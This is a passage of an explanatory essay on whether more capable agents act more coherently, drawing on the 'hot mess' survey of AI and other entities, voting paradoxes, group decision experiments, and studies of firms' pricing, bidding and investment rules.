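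In both examples, the share of an agent's abilities that work well together falls while the total amount of well-coordinated activity rises. Sohl-Dickstein similarly suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 90% of them coherently would have an effectiveness of 9, while one with 100 units that applies only 40% coherently would have an effectiveness of 40. A more intelligent agent could therefore be less coherent and still better at getting what it wants.

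The Google example supports the hot mess theory if coherence means internal coordination, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an entity's choices are consistent. The ten founders and early employees may have changed their minds every week about the company's purpose, while a large company with a finance department may apply the same rate of return to every investment. The example also follows one company as it grows, whereas the survey compared different entities at one time.

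Sohl-Dickstein thinks the trend might reverse at some level of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent agent could examine its own behavior and make itself more coherent, and he wonders whether people already do this when they found organizations with a mission. He therefore recommends watching for the point where AI models start to become more coherent as they become more intelligent, and treating it as a warning sign.

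### The reprint of 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replication with new raters. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, included the survey in their 2026 paper as one of three settings in which more intelligent systems are less coherent. The other two are their experiments with hard test questions and with small models they trained to imitate an optimization procedure. For the survey, they reused the original 11 raters' rankings but reversed the coherence ranking so that a high rank means incoherence.

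The paper calls the reversed ranking "error-incoherence", a term it also uses for the share of a model's error that varies from one attempt to the next. No rater estimated that kind of variation. Someone who put Congress near the bottom for coherence, for example, wasn't predicting how its mistakes would vary if it faced the same vote 30 times. An earlier version of the abstract used "incoherence", which describes the experiments on AI models less exactly but fits the survey better.

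*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted soon after the paper came out, calls it "unserious" to present the survey as a separate line of evidence, and argues that if the survey shows anything of interest, it is that coherence as the raters understood it has nothing to do with an agent's ability to harm others. The complaint about separate evidence is partly fair, because Sohl-Dickstein had already presented these results as support for the hot mess theory in 2023, and repeating them three years later doesn't strengthen the case. But Hägele and colleagues state that the data come from the earlier blog post, and their experiments on AI models don't depend on them.

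### A better survey

Sohl-Dickstein ended his post by suggesting improvements, such as defining both traits more precisely and giving different raters different definitions of coherence to see how the results change. If one group ranked entities by how single-minded they are and another by how much they undermine themselves, we could see whether the trend holds for both definitions or only one. This would clarify what the raters meant more than any other change.

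He would also replace the long sorting task with simple comparisons, such as "Is an ostrich or an ant smarter?" Sixty entities make 1,770 possible pairs, but no one would have to judge them all. A computer could combine the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players from their game results. On the usual scale, a gap of 200 points would predict that about 76% of raters consider the higher-scoring entity smarter. Biologists could compare only animals and political scientists only governments, and researchers could add hundreds of entities without overloading the raters.

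Other proposals include recruiting a broader group of raters, choosing entities more systematically, and registering the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. Sohl-Dickstein would also ask about traits such as trustworthiness and how much damage an entity can do.

He thinks it would be even better to use measurements instead of opinions. For intelligence, researchers could use IQ in people, brain size relative to body size in animals, and parameter count or training computation in AI models. Coherence is harder to measure, but for AI models he suggests checking whether performance stays the same when researchers slightly change the task or the random seed. Hägele and colleagues later did something similar.

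For living things and organizations, Sohl-Dickstein would find a limited resource, such as food, time, money or staff, and measure incoherence as the fraction spent on activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction or, in an organization, to its mission. This requires many decisions about which activities count. Suppose a charity has 100 employees, of whom 60 run its programs, 30 raise money and 10 produce reports that nobody reads. Its incoherence is 10% if fundraising serves the mission and 40% if it doesn't. Animals that play or spend months courting a mate present the same difficulty. Sohl-Dickstein hopes the trend will be large enough to appear however these decisions are made, and proposes testing whether it does.

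The measure would also miss some kinds of incoherence. If half of the program staff moved homeless families into apartments on the edge of town and the other half moved them back to be near a school, all 60 staff would be working on the mission, so the measure would count all their hours as coherent.

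## Are groups more consistent than their members, or less?

A group can be more consistent than its members when they want the same thing and make unrelated mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. But when members want different things, the group's decisions can contradict each other even if no member has contradictory preferences.

### Why voting cancels some errors and strengthens others

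Suppose each member of a committee picks the worse of two options 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three will pick it about 22% of the time, and a majority of nine about 10%. But if each member picks the worse option 70% of the time, a majority of nine will pick it about 90% of the time.

Voting therefore strengthens whatever tendency most members share, including a bias. Among the philosophers in the framing experiment, 79% chose the gamble under one wording and 32% under the other. If randomly picked groups of nine had decided by majority vote without discussion, about 98% of the groups would have chosen the gamble under the first wording and about 13% under the second. The gap would have grown from 47 percentage points to 85.

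### Voting in circles

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet described how consistent voters can produce an inconsistent majority. Suppose a town council with three members is deciding whether to turn an empty lot into a library, a park or a swimming pool.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | library | park | pool |
| Boris | park | pool | library |
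| Chloe | pool | library | park |

Ana and Chloe outvote Boris to choose the library over the park. Ana and Boris outvote Chloe to choose the park over the pool. Boris and Chloe outvote Ana to choose the pool over the library. The council's preferences form the same kind of cycle as those of the academic with three contracts, so an architect who charged a small fee for each change of plan could keep collecting it.

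*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, uses the same pattern to show how pooling many people's choices can mislead economists. If they treated the council as one person, that person would choose the library over the park two-thirds of the time and the park over the pool two-thirds of the time, but the library over the pool only one-third of the time. The apparent inconsistency would come entirely from differences between people.

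If each council member were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6% of the time. Real preferences aren't random, and some patterns rule out cycles. For example, if the options were a small, a medium and a large library, and nobody ranked the medium one last, the three members' majority votes could not form a cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

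In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority voting is not the only method with this kind of problem. He considered every possible rule for turning the members' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and asked whether any rule could meet these conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings the members may have.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
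- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences the group always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second, because it can produce cycles. A points system avoids cycles but fails the fourth. Suppose each member of a five-person council gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three members rank the library first, the park second and the pool third. The other two rank the park first, the pool second and the library third. The park wins with 7 points, against 6 for the library and 2 for the pool.

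Now suppose the pool turns out to be illegal, and the council votes again on the other two options. The library wins by three votes to two. No member has changed their mind about the library or the park, but the council chose the park from three options and the library from two. No single ranking could explain both choices, so the points system avoids one kind of inconsistency by allowing another.

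Arrow's theorem shows that every rule without a dictator breaks one of the other conditions for some set of rankings. It doesn't show how often real groups have such rankings.

### Three judges and a contract

Groups also contradict themselves about facts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

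| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge reasons correctly, but the three majority answers contradict each other. The court finds the defendant not liable if it votes only on liability, but liable if it votes on the other two questions and applies the law to the results. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group whose members discuss connected questions.

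A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay raise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that it makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Three workers each doubt a different point. Each point therefore wins by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose buying the guard.

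The same thing can happen gradually. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. If a different majority rejects cuts to other spending in September, the party has promised a budget it can fund only by borrowing.

Arrow's theorem is about ranking options. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), a later paper with the same main title, points out that the theorem doesn't apply straightforwardly to connected judgments. List and Pettit therefore proved a separate theorem, which shows that a procedure can't guarantee the group a complete and logically consistent set of answers if the procedure accepts any logically consistent views the members may have, treats all members alike, and settles every question in the same way.

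This result, too, shows only that a conflict can happen, not how often it does. If three judges each answered the questions about the contract and the breach by tossing a coin for each question, the majority's answers would conflict in about 9% of cases. If the judges always agreed, the majority's answers would never conflict.

### Patient and impatient members

A group can be inconsistent even if its members differ only in how patient they are. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) studies groups that share the same benefits over time, such as a couple with a joint budget. It describes patience with a discount factor, the fraction of a benefit's value that remains after a one-period wait.

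Suppose Eva has a yearly discount factor of 0.5, Frank has one of 0.9, and they decide together by averaging their valuations. They can have 10 units of benefit now or 12 next year. The 12 units are worth 6 to Eva and 10.8 to Frank, for an average of 8.4, so they take the 10 now.

They also have to plan for a choice between 10 units in year 10 and 12 units in year 11. Both are worth less than 0.01 to Eva today. To Frank, the 10 units are worth 3.49 and the 12 units 3.77. The averages are 1.75 and 1.89, so the couple plan to wait for the 12. When year 10 comes, they face the same choice they faced at the start, and take the 10.

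| Years until the earlier benefit | Average value of 10 units then | Average value of 12 units a year later | Couple's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 8.40 | 10 units |
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.36 | 10 units |
| 2 | 5.30 | 5.12 | 10 units |
| 3 | 4.27 | 4.31 | 12 units |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.89 | 12 units |

Alone, Eva would always take the 10 and Frank would always wait. Together they behave like Dan, whose preference for waiting disappeared as the reward got closer, so a trader could take their money in the same way.

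Eva and Frank could avoid this by agreeing to use a discount factor of 0.7 for every decision. But then they might choose an option that both like less than another. Suppose one plan brings 48 units now and 100 in two years, while another brings 140 in one year. Eva values the first plan at 73 and the second at 70. Frank values them at 129 and 126. With a factor of 0.7, however, the first plan is worth 97 and the second 98, so the couple would choose the second even though both prefer the first.

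Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem is general. When members discount the future at different rates, a group that follows a single well-behaved utility function and respects unanimous preferences can make consistent choices over time only if one member's preferences always prevail. Adding up the members' utilities makes the group more impatient about the near future than the distant future, as with Eva and Frank. Voting instead produces cycles, unless the options are very limited.

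They also asked people to act as planners and choose benefits for others whose discount factors differed from one another. Three quarters of the planners were more impatient about the near future than about the distant future, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. Some planners may also have made ordinary mistakes, so the differences in the others' patience may not explain all of the inconsistency.

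Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency is too strict because it requires a group both to keep to its plans and to judge the future the same way every year. A group can keep to its plans if it drops the second requirement. Each year, it would multiply each member's weight in decisions by that member's discount factor, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

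This would keep Eva and Frank to their plan, but it would leave Frank to decide almost everything. By year 10, Eva's weight would have fallen from 50% to about 0.3%. Waiting for the 12 units would then be worth about 10.8, more than the 10 available at once, so the couple would wait.

Dividing the benefits can be fairer. Millner and Heal imagine twins, one patient and one impatient, who inherit a fortune at 60. If a planner gives each twin half, each can spend her share as she likes and nobody has to reconsider the division. A planner who came back after ten years and gave the twins equal weight again would want to move money from the patient twin to the impatient one, who had spent more of hers. However, many groups make decisions about things they can't divide, such as where to live or what laws to have.

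### What happens when people decide in teams?

*Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviewed economic experiments and found that groups' choices were usually closer than individuals' to those of the rational, self-interested player in game theory. In one game, a player can send money to a partner, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to return. According to Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (2012), a summary of the review, groups send and return less than individuals do. Part of the difference is therefore about goals, and groups may be more selfish in such games without being any more coherent.

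Groups make fewer errors of logic, at least when their members can talk to each other. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) asked 361 students whether a woman who cares about social justice was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Some students answered alone, while others first discussed the question in groups of two or three.

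| | Alone | In pairs | In threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, no reward for being right | 58.1% | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Expected if anyone who sees the answer convinces the others | 58.1% | 33.8% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers, $4 for being right | 33.0% | 13.2% | 10.4% |
| Expected if anyone who sees the answer convinces the others | 33.0% | 10.9% | 3.6% |

Students in groups still gave their own answers, so the improvement came from discussion rather than voting. If groups of three had voted without discussion and with no reward for being right, about 62% of the groups would have been wrong. Discussion could have helped more, though, since some students who knew the right answer evidently failed to convince their partners.

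Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, separated the effects of talking and voting in an experiment with 156 students in groups of three. Most students chose between lotteries alone, then as a group, then alone again. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous. The rest of the students served as a control group and chose alone throughout.

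One kind of question had a right answer that was easy to miss. For example, lottery A paid €35 on four faces of a 20-sided die, €30 on one face and €5 on three. Lottery B paid €35 on five faces, €10 on two and €5 on one. B is better because it improves some of A's prizes and leaves the others unchanged. But A looks attractive because it seems to have two large prizes.

| Share choosing the better lottery | Alone at first | If members had voted on those first choices | As a group | Alone afterwards |
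|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups deciding by majority | 43% | 42% | 64% | 62% |
| Groups deciding unanimously | 32% | 22% | 49% | 50% |

Students in the control group also improved with practice, from 43% to 49% and then 56%. Groups improved more than the control group only if somebody explained why one lottery was better, which happened in nearly 40% of groups. The members of those groups also chose better on their own afterwards. Voting on the members' first choices would have made the results slightly or considerably worse, as expected when most members are wrong, although Baillon and colleagues credit voting with part of the improvement.

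### When teams do worse

Discussion helped much less with choices that depended on taste. Many people prefer a certain €9 to an 80% chance of €12, but prefer a 20% chance of €12 to a 25% chance of €9. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so anyone who maximizes expected utility must choose the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times. The French economist Maurice Allais made this kind of inconsistency famous in 1953.

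In Baillon and colleagues' experiment, majority groups showed this inconsistent pattern in 56% of their choices and unanimous groups in 59%, compared with 39% for the control group at the same stage. Voting on the members' own first choices would have produced similar figures, so the discussions did not cause the extra inconsistency.

The group's inconsistency arises in the same way as the contradiction between the judges. Suppose one member chooses the safer lottery both times, another chooses the riskier one both times, and a third chooses the safer one first and the riskier one second. The safer lottery wins the first vote by two to one and the riskier one wins the second by the same margin, so the group is inconsistent even though two of its three members are consistent.

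Baillon and colleagues consider a large population in which 30% of people always choose the safer lottery, 30% always choose the riskier one, and 40% switch in the same direction. They calculate that 60% of individuals would be consistent, but about 57% of randomly formed groups of three would be inconsistent if they decided by majority vote. Voting can also have the opposite effect. If 40% of people always chose the safer lottery and the rest were equally divided between the two ways of switching, most individuals would be inconsistent, but about 57% of groups would be consistent because the two kinds of switchers would tend to cancel each other out.

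Other experiments have found little difference. In *Suggested further reading*, which accompanies their review, Charness and Sutter mention two studies in which groups violated expected utility theory about as often as individuals. Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock (2011), in *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights*, used GARP to test 102 students, who each came with a friend or romantic partner. The students divided €10 among wine, orange juice and M&Ms at nine sets of prices, once alone and once as a pair. About 92% of individuals and 90% of pairs had no violations.

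The test was fairly demanding, since 82% of simulated participants who chose at random failed it. But 92% of individuals already scored perfectly, so pairs had little room to do better. Participants could also use a calculator and correct earlier choices, which families and committees usually can't do.

A more informative test would compare groups and individuals on the CCEI, which also measures the size of violations. *Collective Rationality* (Cai, 2025) is a registered plan for such an experiment, in which 320 people would do the two-account task alone and then in groups of three or five. It contains no results.

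### How ant colonies avoid a bias

Ant colonies can choose more consistently than the ants in them. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave single ants and whole colonies a choice between two nests. Adding an inferior third nest changed single ants' preferences between the original two, but not the colonies' preferences.

An inferior option that has this effect is called a decoy, and decoys influence people too. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a related experiment with 26 colonies, which split about equally between two nests. When the researchers added a decoy that resembled one of the nests but was worse because it was brighter inside, the colonies ignored it.

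A colony's decision comes from local interactions among many ants. No single ant has to compare all the nests, so the decoy has no such comparison to distort. Majority voting wouldn't explain the result, because if every ant had compared all three nests, a vote would have strengthened their shared bias, as it would have among the philosophers.

A company could try the same thing by asking each interviewer to score only one job applicant, so that a weak applicant couldn't make a similar but stronger one look better. However, the interviewers would need to want the same qualities and use the scale in the same way, and they would have much more trouble agreeing than ants from one colony have when judging nests.

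### What makes a group consistent?

A group can be consistent even if its members have different goals, as long as they agree on how to trade those goals off. Suppose one hospital manager thinks preventing a serious complication is worth $100,000, and another thinks it is worth $300,000. If they agree to always use $200,000, their decisions will be consistent. But if each manager wins half of the arguments, the hospital may pay $250,000 to prevent a complication on Monday and refuse to pay $150,000 to prevent the same complication on Tuesday.

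The students who bought wine and chocolate in pairs seem to have compromised in a fairly steady way. Bruyneel and colleagues found that the best model of their choices let the balance of power between the partners vary within limits. If the balance had been fixed, two consistent partners would always have passed the GARP test together, because their compromise would have worked like one person's preferences. Eva and Frank show that a fixed compromise is not enough for consistency when people differ in patience.

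List and Pettit show that it also helps if members can be lined up in a single row so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all at one end and those who answer no are all at the other. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that person's. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but List and Pettit note that people dispute how well it brings views together.

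Discussion is more reliable when somebody can demonstrate the right answer. It also helps people work harder. *Effort and Performance*, an experiment on group decisions, found that people who shared the results but couldn't communicate put in less effort. Groups that could communicate did as well as their best member would have done alone. But when members want different things, nobody can settle the disagreement by demonstrating a right answer.

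Such groups can still be consistent if their members give up some equality. They might let a chairperson decide everything, or decide only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit observe that company directors often have this kind of authority, though shareholders can revolt. Otherwise, the group can accept some conflict between its goals, as many firms do.

A group can also follow a fixed procedure, such as voting only on the premises and accepting whatever conclusion follows. This would make the court's three answers consistent, but the defendant would lose a case that two of the three judges thought he should win. The members would also have to agree on which questions count as premises, and those who can foresee the result may disagree about that too.

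## Do more capable firms act more as if they had a single objective?

A firm is a group of people who want different things, so its decisions can conflict in the same ways as a council's or a couple's. Introductory economics simplifies this by treating the firm as a single decision maker that wants profit. Firms also compete, and those that waste too much money go out of business. Two classic theories disagree about how this competition affects a firm's goals.

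### A coalition or a survivor

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March describe a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who never fully settle their conflicts. Each department works on its own part of a problem. The firm aims for results that are good enough rather than the best possible, and it pursues its goals one at a time.

Suppose the sales manager of a furniture company wants full warehouses so that customers never have to wait, while the finance manager wants empty ones because stock ties up cash. In spring customers complain about delays, and the company pays workers overtime to build up stock. In fall the bank complains about the company's debts, and the company sells the stock at a discount. Each decision solves the immediate problem, but together they cost the company both the overtime and the discount.

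Cyert and March think firms can function with conflicting goals, partly because the complaints rarely come at the same time and partly because successful firms have slack, meaning more money and staff than they need. If they are right, success could make a firm's goals less unified, because a firm with more slack can leave more conflicts unsettled.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) explains how firms could look purposeful whatever happens inside them. Alchian imagines thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so eventually only the travelers on that road are still moving. They were just lucky, but an observer might call them wise. In the same way, firms that happen to suit current conditions survive and the others disappear.

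This can make a whole industry respond sensibly to change even if no firm does. Suppose wages rise and every manager refuses to adjust the workforce. Firms that already used few workers will now have lower costs than the others and be more likely to survive, so the average firm will use fewer workers.

In an early article, Alchian argues that a firm survives if it makes some profit, which only requires it to be better than its actual competitors. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. His claim is weaker than the assumption that firms maximize profit, but *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of his early work, notes that mainstream economists value the article as a defense of that assumption.

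Alchian also doubts that firms can find the best policy by copying others or by trial and error. He compares them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. Even a firm's long survival is weak evidence of skill. If a million pairs of people tossed coins all day, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss lost the lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

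The two theories are compatible. A quarreling coalition can survive for decades if its competitors are quarreling coalitions too.

A firm can also work against itself because of how it pays people, even if its owner has only one goal. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that most jobs include several tasks, and that a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. The paper uses this to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

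Suppose a mechanic on a fixed salary is willing to work eight hours a day and doesn't mind how she divides them. The garage asks for five hours of repairs, worth $80 an hour to the garage, and three hours of safety checks, worth $120 an hour, for a total of $760. The garage can count repairs but not careful checks, so it starts paying her a $20 bonus for each hour's worth of repairs. She now works nine hours and spends them all on repairs. Her work is worth $720, and the garage pays her $180 in bonuses. The garage would do better without the bonus, even though she works an hour more with it.

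### Who bids well for electricity?

Economists can rarely check how close a firm comes to maximizing profit, because they don't know its costs. The Texas electricity market is an exception. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) uses detailed data on what each firm's power plants cost to run to compare the firms' bids between September 2001 and January 2003 with the most profitable bids they could have made.

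Texas generating companies sold most of their power in advance and scheduled their production a day ahead. Demand never matched the schedule exactly, so the grid operator held auctions for last-minute changes. Each firm offered to produce more if the price was high enough and less if it was low enough. A firm that produced less still had to deliver the power it had promised, so it bought the missing amount at the auction price. Buying was profitable whenever that price was below the firm's own cost of generating the power.

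Guadalupe Power Partners had a plant that could produce a megawatt-hour for $28. In one auction, it offered to sell extra power only if the price reached $33, and to cut output only if the price fell to $11. At $31, it would have passed up a profit of $3 on every extra megawatt-hour. At $20, it would have kept spending $28 per megawatt-hour to generate power it could have bought for $8 less.

Hortaçsu and Puller calculated how much each firm could have gained from the auction between 6 and 7 p.m., compared with staying out of it, and how much of that gain it achieved.

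| Firm | Share of Texas generating capacity | Possible gain per hour | Actual gain per hour | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXU | 24% | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39% |
| Reliant | 18% | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79% |
| Central Power and Light | 7% | $2,407 | $185 | 8% |
| Calpine | 5% | $2,214 | $820 | 37% |
| Guadalupe | 2% | $2,380 | $140 | 6% |
| City of Bryan | under 1% | $488 | $221 | 45% |

Firms with more at stake generally did better. Hortaçsu and Puller measured a firm's stake by how much power it would have sold with the best possible bids, so a firm didn't count as large just because it bid well. Each additional 1,000 megawatts was associated with achieving a share of potential gains 52 percentage points higher. The correlation was about 0.39, a rough estimate because there were only 34 firms. There were many exceptions, including the city of Bryan and Central Power and Light.

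*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2017) used data from the same market to estimate how many steps ahead each firm was thinking. In the model, firms at the lowest level ignore their rivals, firms at the next level bid on the assumption that all their rivals are at the lowest level, and so on. Size was the strongest predictor of a firm's level, and its managers' education also mattered, but less. A two-month shutdown of a nuclear plant, which gave firms more power to raise prices, supported the estimates. Firms that the model rated as sophisticated adjusted their bids during the shutdown, while the others did not.

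The weaker bidders had the information they needed to bid better. The grid operator published the combined bids of all firms after two days, so each firm could work out what its rivals had offered. Hortaçsu and Puller tested the simple rule of making the best bid against rivals' offers from three days earlier. Following it would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for perfect bids, and every firm except Reliant would have gained substantially.

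Differences in goals don't explain the results either. After Hortaçsu and Puller adjusted for size, city-owned utilities did at least as well as companies with shareholders, even though they might care less about profit. The same firms made the same kind of mistake in auction after auction because they followed a poor rule, which was to bid so that the grid operator wouldn't call on them. Reliant's success therefore shows that it was better at making money in this auction, not that it had fewer goals than Guadalupe.

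Competition did little to correct the rule. Hortaçsu and Puller found that firms' share of the possible gain rose by about ten percentage points a year, but Hortaçsu and colleagues found that firms offered about as much capacity in the second year as in the first. Only one of the firms they studied had been sold by 2005. This fits Alchian's version of natural selection, because the auctions handled only 2% to 5% of the state's power, so a firm could bid badly in them and still make a profit overall. Selection may be stronger when a decision affects most of a firm's business. Hortaçsu and colleagues cite Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao's study of companies that entered local telephone markets in the United States, which found that the more sophisticated firms were more likely to survive.

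Customers don't always benefit when a firm pursues profit more consistently. In the auctions for which Hortaçsu and Puller had complete cost data, production cost 27% more than necessary. Six firms that bid strategically, including Reliant, caused about a fifth of the extra cost by holding back power to raise the price. The other firms caused the rest by keeping cheap plants out of the auction.

### One rule for every store and every project

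Most supermarket chains in the United States charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though the chains are large, experienced and under heavy competition. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, studied 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores. For each additional $10,000 in customers' average income, prices were only about 0.5% higher between stores in the same chain, compared with 4.2% higher between chains.

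A store's most profitable price depends on how sensitive its customers are to price. Suppose a 1% price increase reduces unit sales by *e* percent, where *e* is greater than 1 and the same at every price. The most profitable price is then the cost of the product multiplied by *e*/(*e* − 1). In a typical chain, *e* was about 2.2 in stores with less sensitive customers and 2.8 in stores with more sensitive ones. An item that costs the chain $1 should therefore sell for $1.82 in the first kind of store and $1.55 in the second, a difference of 17%. The actual difference was 0.4%.

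DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median food chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by setting the best price in each store. This estimate depends on their model of demand, which they checked using 114 stores that moved from one chain to another. The stores quickly adopted their new owner's prices, although their customers were presumably much the same as before. The long-run effects of these price changes broadly agreed with the model.

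The chains make the same kind of error in every store, so it isn't random. Conflicting goals could explain it, but other explanations are more likely. Managers and industry analysts mostly gave DellaVigna and Gentzkow two reasons, inertia and the fear that customers would resent paying more than people in another neighborhood. The researchers suspect that inertia matters more. An earlier version of the paper found the most support for the fixed costs of managing more complicated prices.

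If chains price uniformly mainly because they fear resentment, uniform pricing may not be a mistake. A chain that gives up $16 million a year to protect its reputation could be trading short-term profit for long-term profit at a steady rate.

Firms also seem to use a single discount rate for investments that differ in risk. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a firm reduces a project's future income when deciding whether the project is worth its cost, and it should be higher for riskier projects. Suppose a company uses 10% for everything. It can spend $100 on a safe project that will pay $108 in a year, for which the right rate is 6%, or on a risky one that will pay $112 on average, for which the right rate is 14%. At 10%, only the risky project appears to be worth more than $100, so the company chooses it and rejects the safe one. At the right rates, the safe project is worth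 $101.90 and the risky one $98.20.

In *The WACC Fallacy* (2015), Philipp Krüger, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar found the pattern this mistake would produce. Firms with several lines of business invested more in divisions that were riskier than their main business and less in divisions that were safer. The stock market also reacted less favorably when a firm took over a company in a riskier industry than its own. The researchers inferred from these patterns that firms used a single rate, so something else may explain some of the investment.

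Using the same rate for every project looks consistent. It resembles the choices of the participant who puts every point into the blue account, which pass the ordinary consistency test but ignore something that matters. A common rate may also prevent disputes between divisions. If each division could argue for its own rate, every manager would have a reason to describe their projects as safe. The error comes from a wrong rule that the divisions share, but the firm may keep the rule because their goals conflict.

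### An airline with three pricing departments

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) examines decisions at a large, unnamed American airline. The airline gave the researchers two years of data on 470 routes, along with its departments' forecasts and the code of its pricing program.

Three departments influence the price of an airline seat. Network planning decides where to fly and how many seats to offer. Pricing lists the possible fares for each route. Revenue management forecasts how many people will want to fly at each price. A program then combines these inputs and decides how many seats to sell at each fare. The program handles every flight separately, even if the airline has another flight to the same city an hour later. It has hardly changed in 25 years.

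The departments' inputs are inconsistent. In 98% of cases, the revenue department's own estimates implied that raising the cheapest fare on the menu would have brought in more money from fewer passengers. A program that maximized profit would never offer such a low fare, but the airline's program does whenever it forecasts enough empty seats.

The revenue department knows this and compensates by exaggerating its forecasts. Its predictions were 15% above actual demand on average, and almost 25% above when the flight was still months away. The inflated forecasts make the program save more seats for later customers and stop selling the cheap ones sooner. The exaggeration reduced the share of underpriced flights to 38%, from the 98% it would otherwise have been.

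These two errors partly cancel out, so correcting only one would make things worse. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that the airline would lose about 5% of its revenue if the pricing department removed the fares that looked too low. It would also lose revenue if the revenue department forecast more honestly. As with Alchian's grasshopper, neither department can improve the result by changing only its own work, although changing everything together might.

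Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated the prices that a single, perfectly informed decision maker would have set on the airline's routes with one or two flights a day. Those prices would have raised revenue by 14%. Vacationers would have benefited from cheaper early fares, while business travelers, who book late, would have paid much more.

The airline's departments contradict each other even though they agree on the goal. Hortaçsu and colleagues found no sign in the airline's performance measures that the departments wanted different things, and their behavior makes sense if each is trying to maximize the whole airline's profit within its own responsibilities. Unlike the town council, whose votes went in circles because its members disagreed about what to build, the departments coordinate poorly, and the crude program they all have to use makes this worse.

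The performance measures do matter a little. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that exaggerating the forecasts by over 50% more would raise revenue by less than 1%. Analysts avoid this, apparently because the airline also judges them on forecast accuracy. Accuracy is easy to measure and usually desirable, but here rewarding it costs the airline a little money, much as the repair bonus did for the garage.

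Other airlines are unlikely to drive this one out of business by pricing better. Job advertisements show that all the major airlines divide the work in the same way, as do hotel chains, cruise lines and car rental companies.

### The insurance lottery

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company. Several of its underwriters, who decide what to charge customers, separately set premiums for the same imaginary clients. The researchers then divided the difference between each pair of underwriters' premiums by the average of the two. Executives expected a typical difference of about 10%, but it was 55%, as between quotes of $8,000 and $14,000. Among the employees who estimate the cost of claims, it was 43%.

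The executives had no easy way to notice this, because normally only one underwriter handles each client. High and low quotes also don't cancel out, though the executives may have assumed they did. Suppose two identical clients will each cost the company $10,000 in claims, and the right premium is $11,000. At that price, the company earns $2,000 in total. If one underwriter quotes $8,000 and another $14,000, the average is still $11,000. But the first client accepts and the second goes to a competitor, so the company loses $2,000.

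For the company, this spread is mostly random error, because a client's premium depends on which underwriter happens to be available. Some of it may come from lasting differences, with one underwriter always more cautious than another. But they all had the same task of finding the right premium, so the spread is poor evidence of conflicting goals, though it is strong evidence against choice consistency. No single ranking could explain why the company would insure a client for $8,000 on Monday and refuse to insure an identical one for less than $14,000 on Tuesday. A broker who could submit the same client to several underwriters could exploit this by taking the lowest quote.

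As with other erratic errors, averaging would help. If the company averaged the independent judgments of four underwriters, it would halve the spread.

### Are crude rules good enough?

Many economists would reply that these firms are behaving sensibly. Better decisions cost money, and a firm that spent $5 million on improving its decisions to gain $3 million would lower its profit. On this view, a firm can follow crude rules because it is pursuing a single goal.

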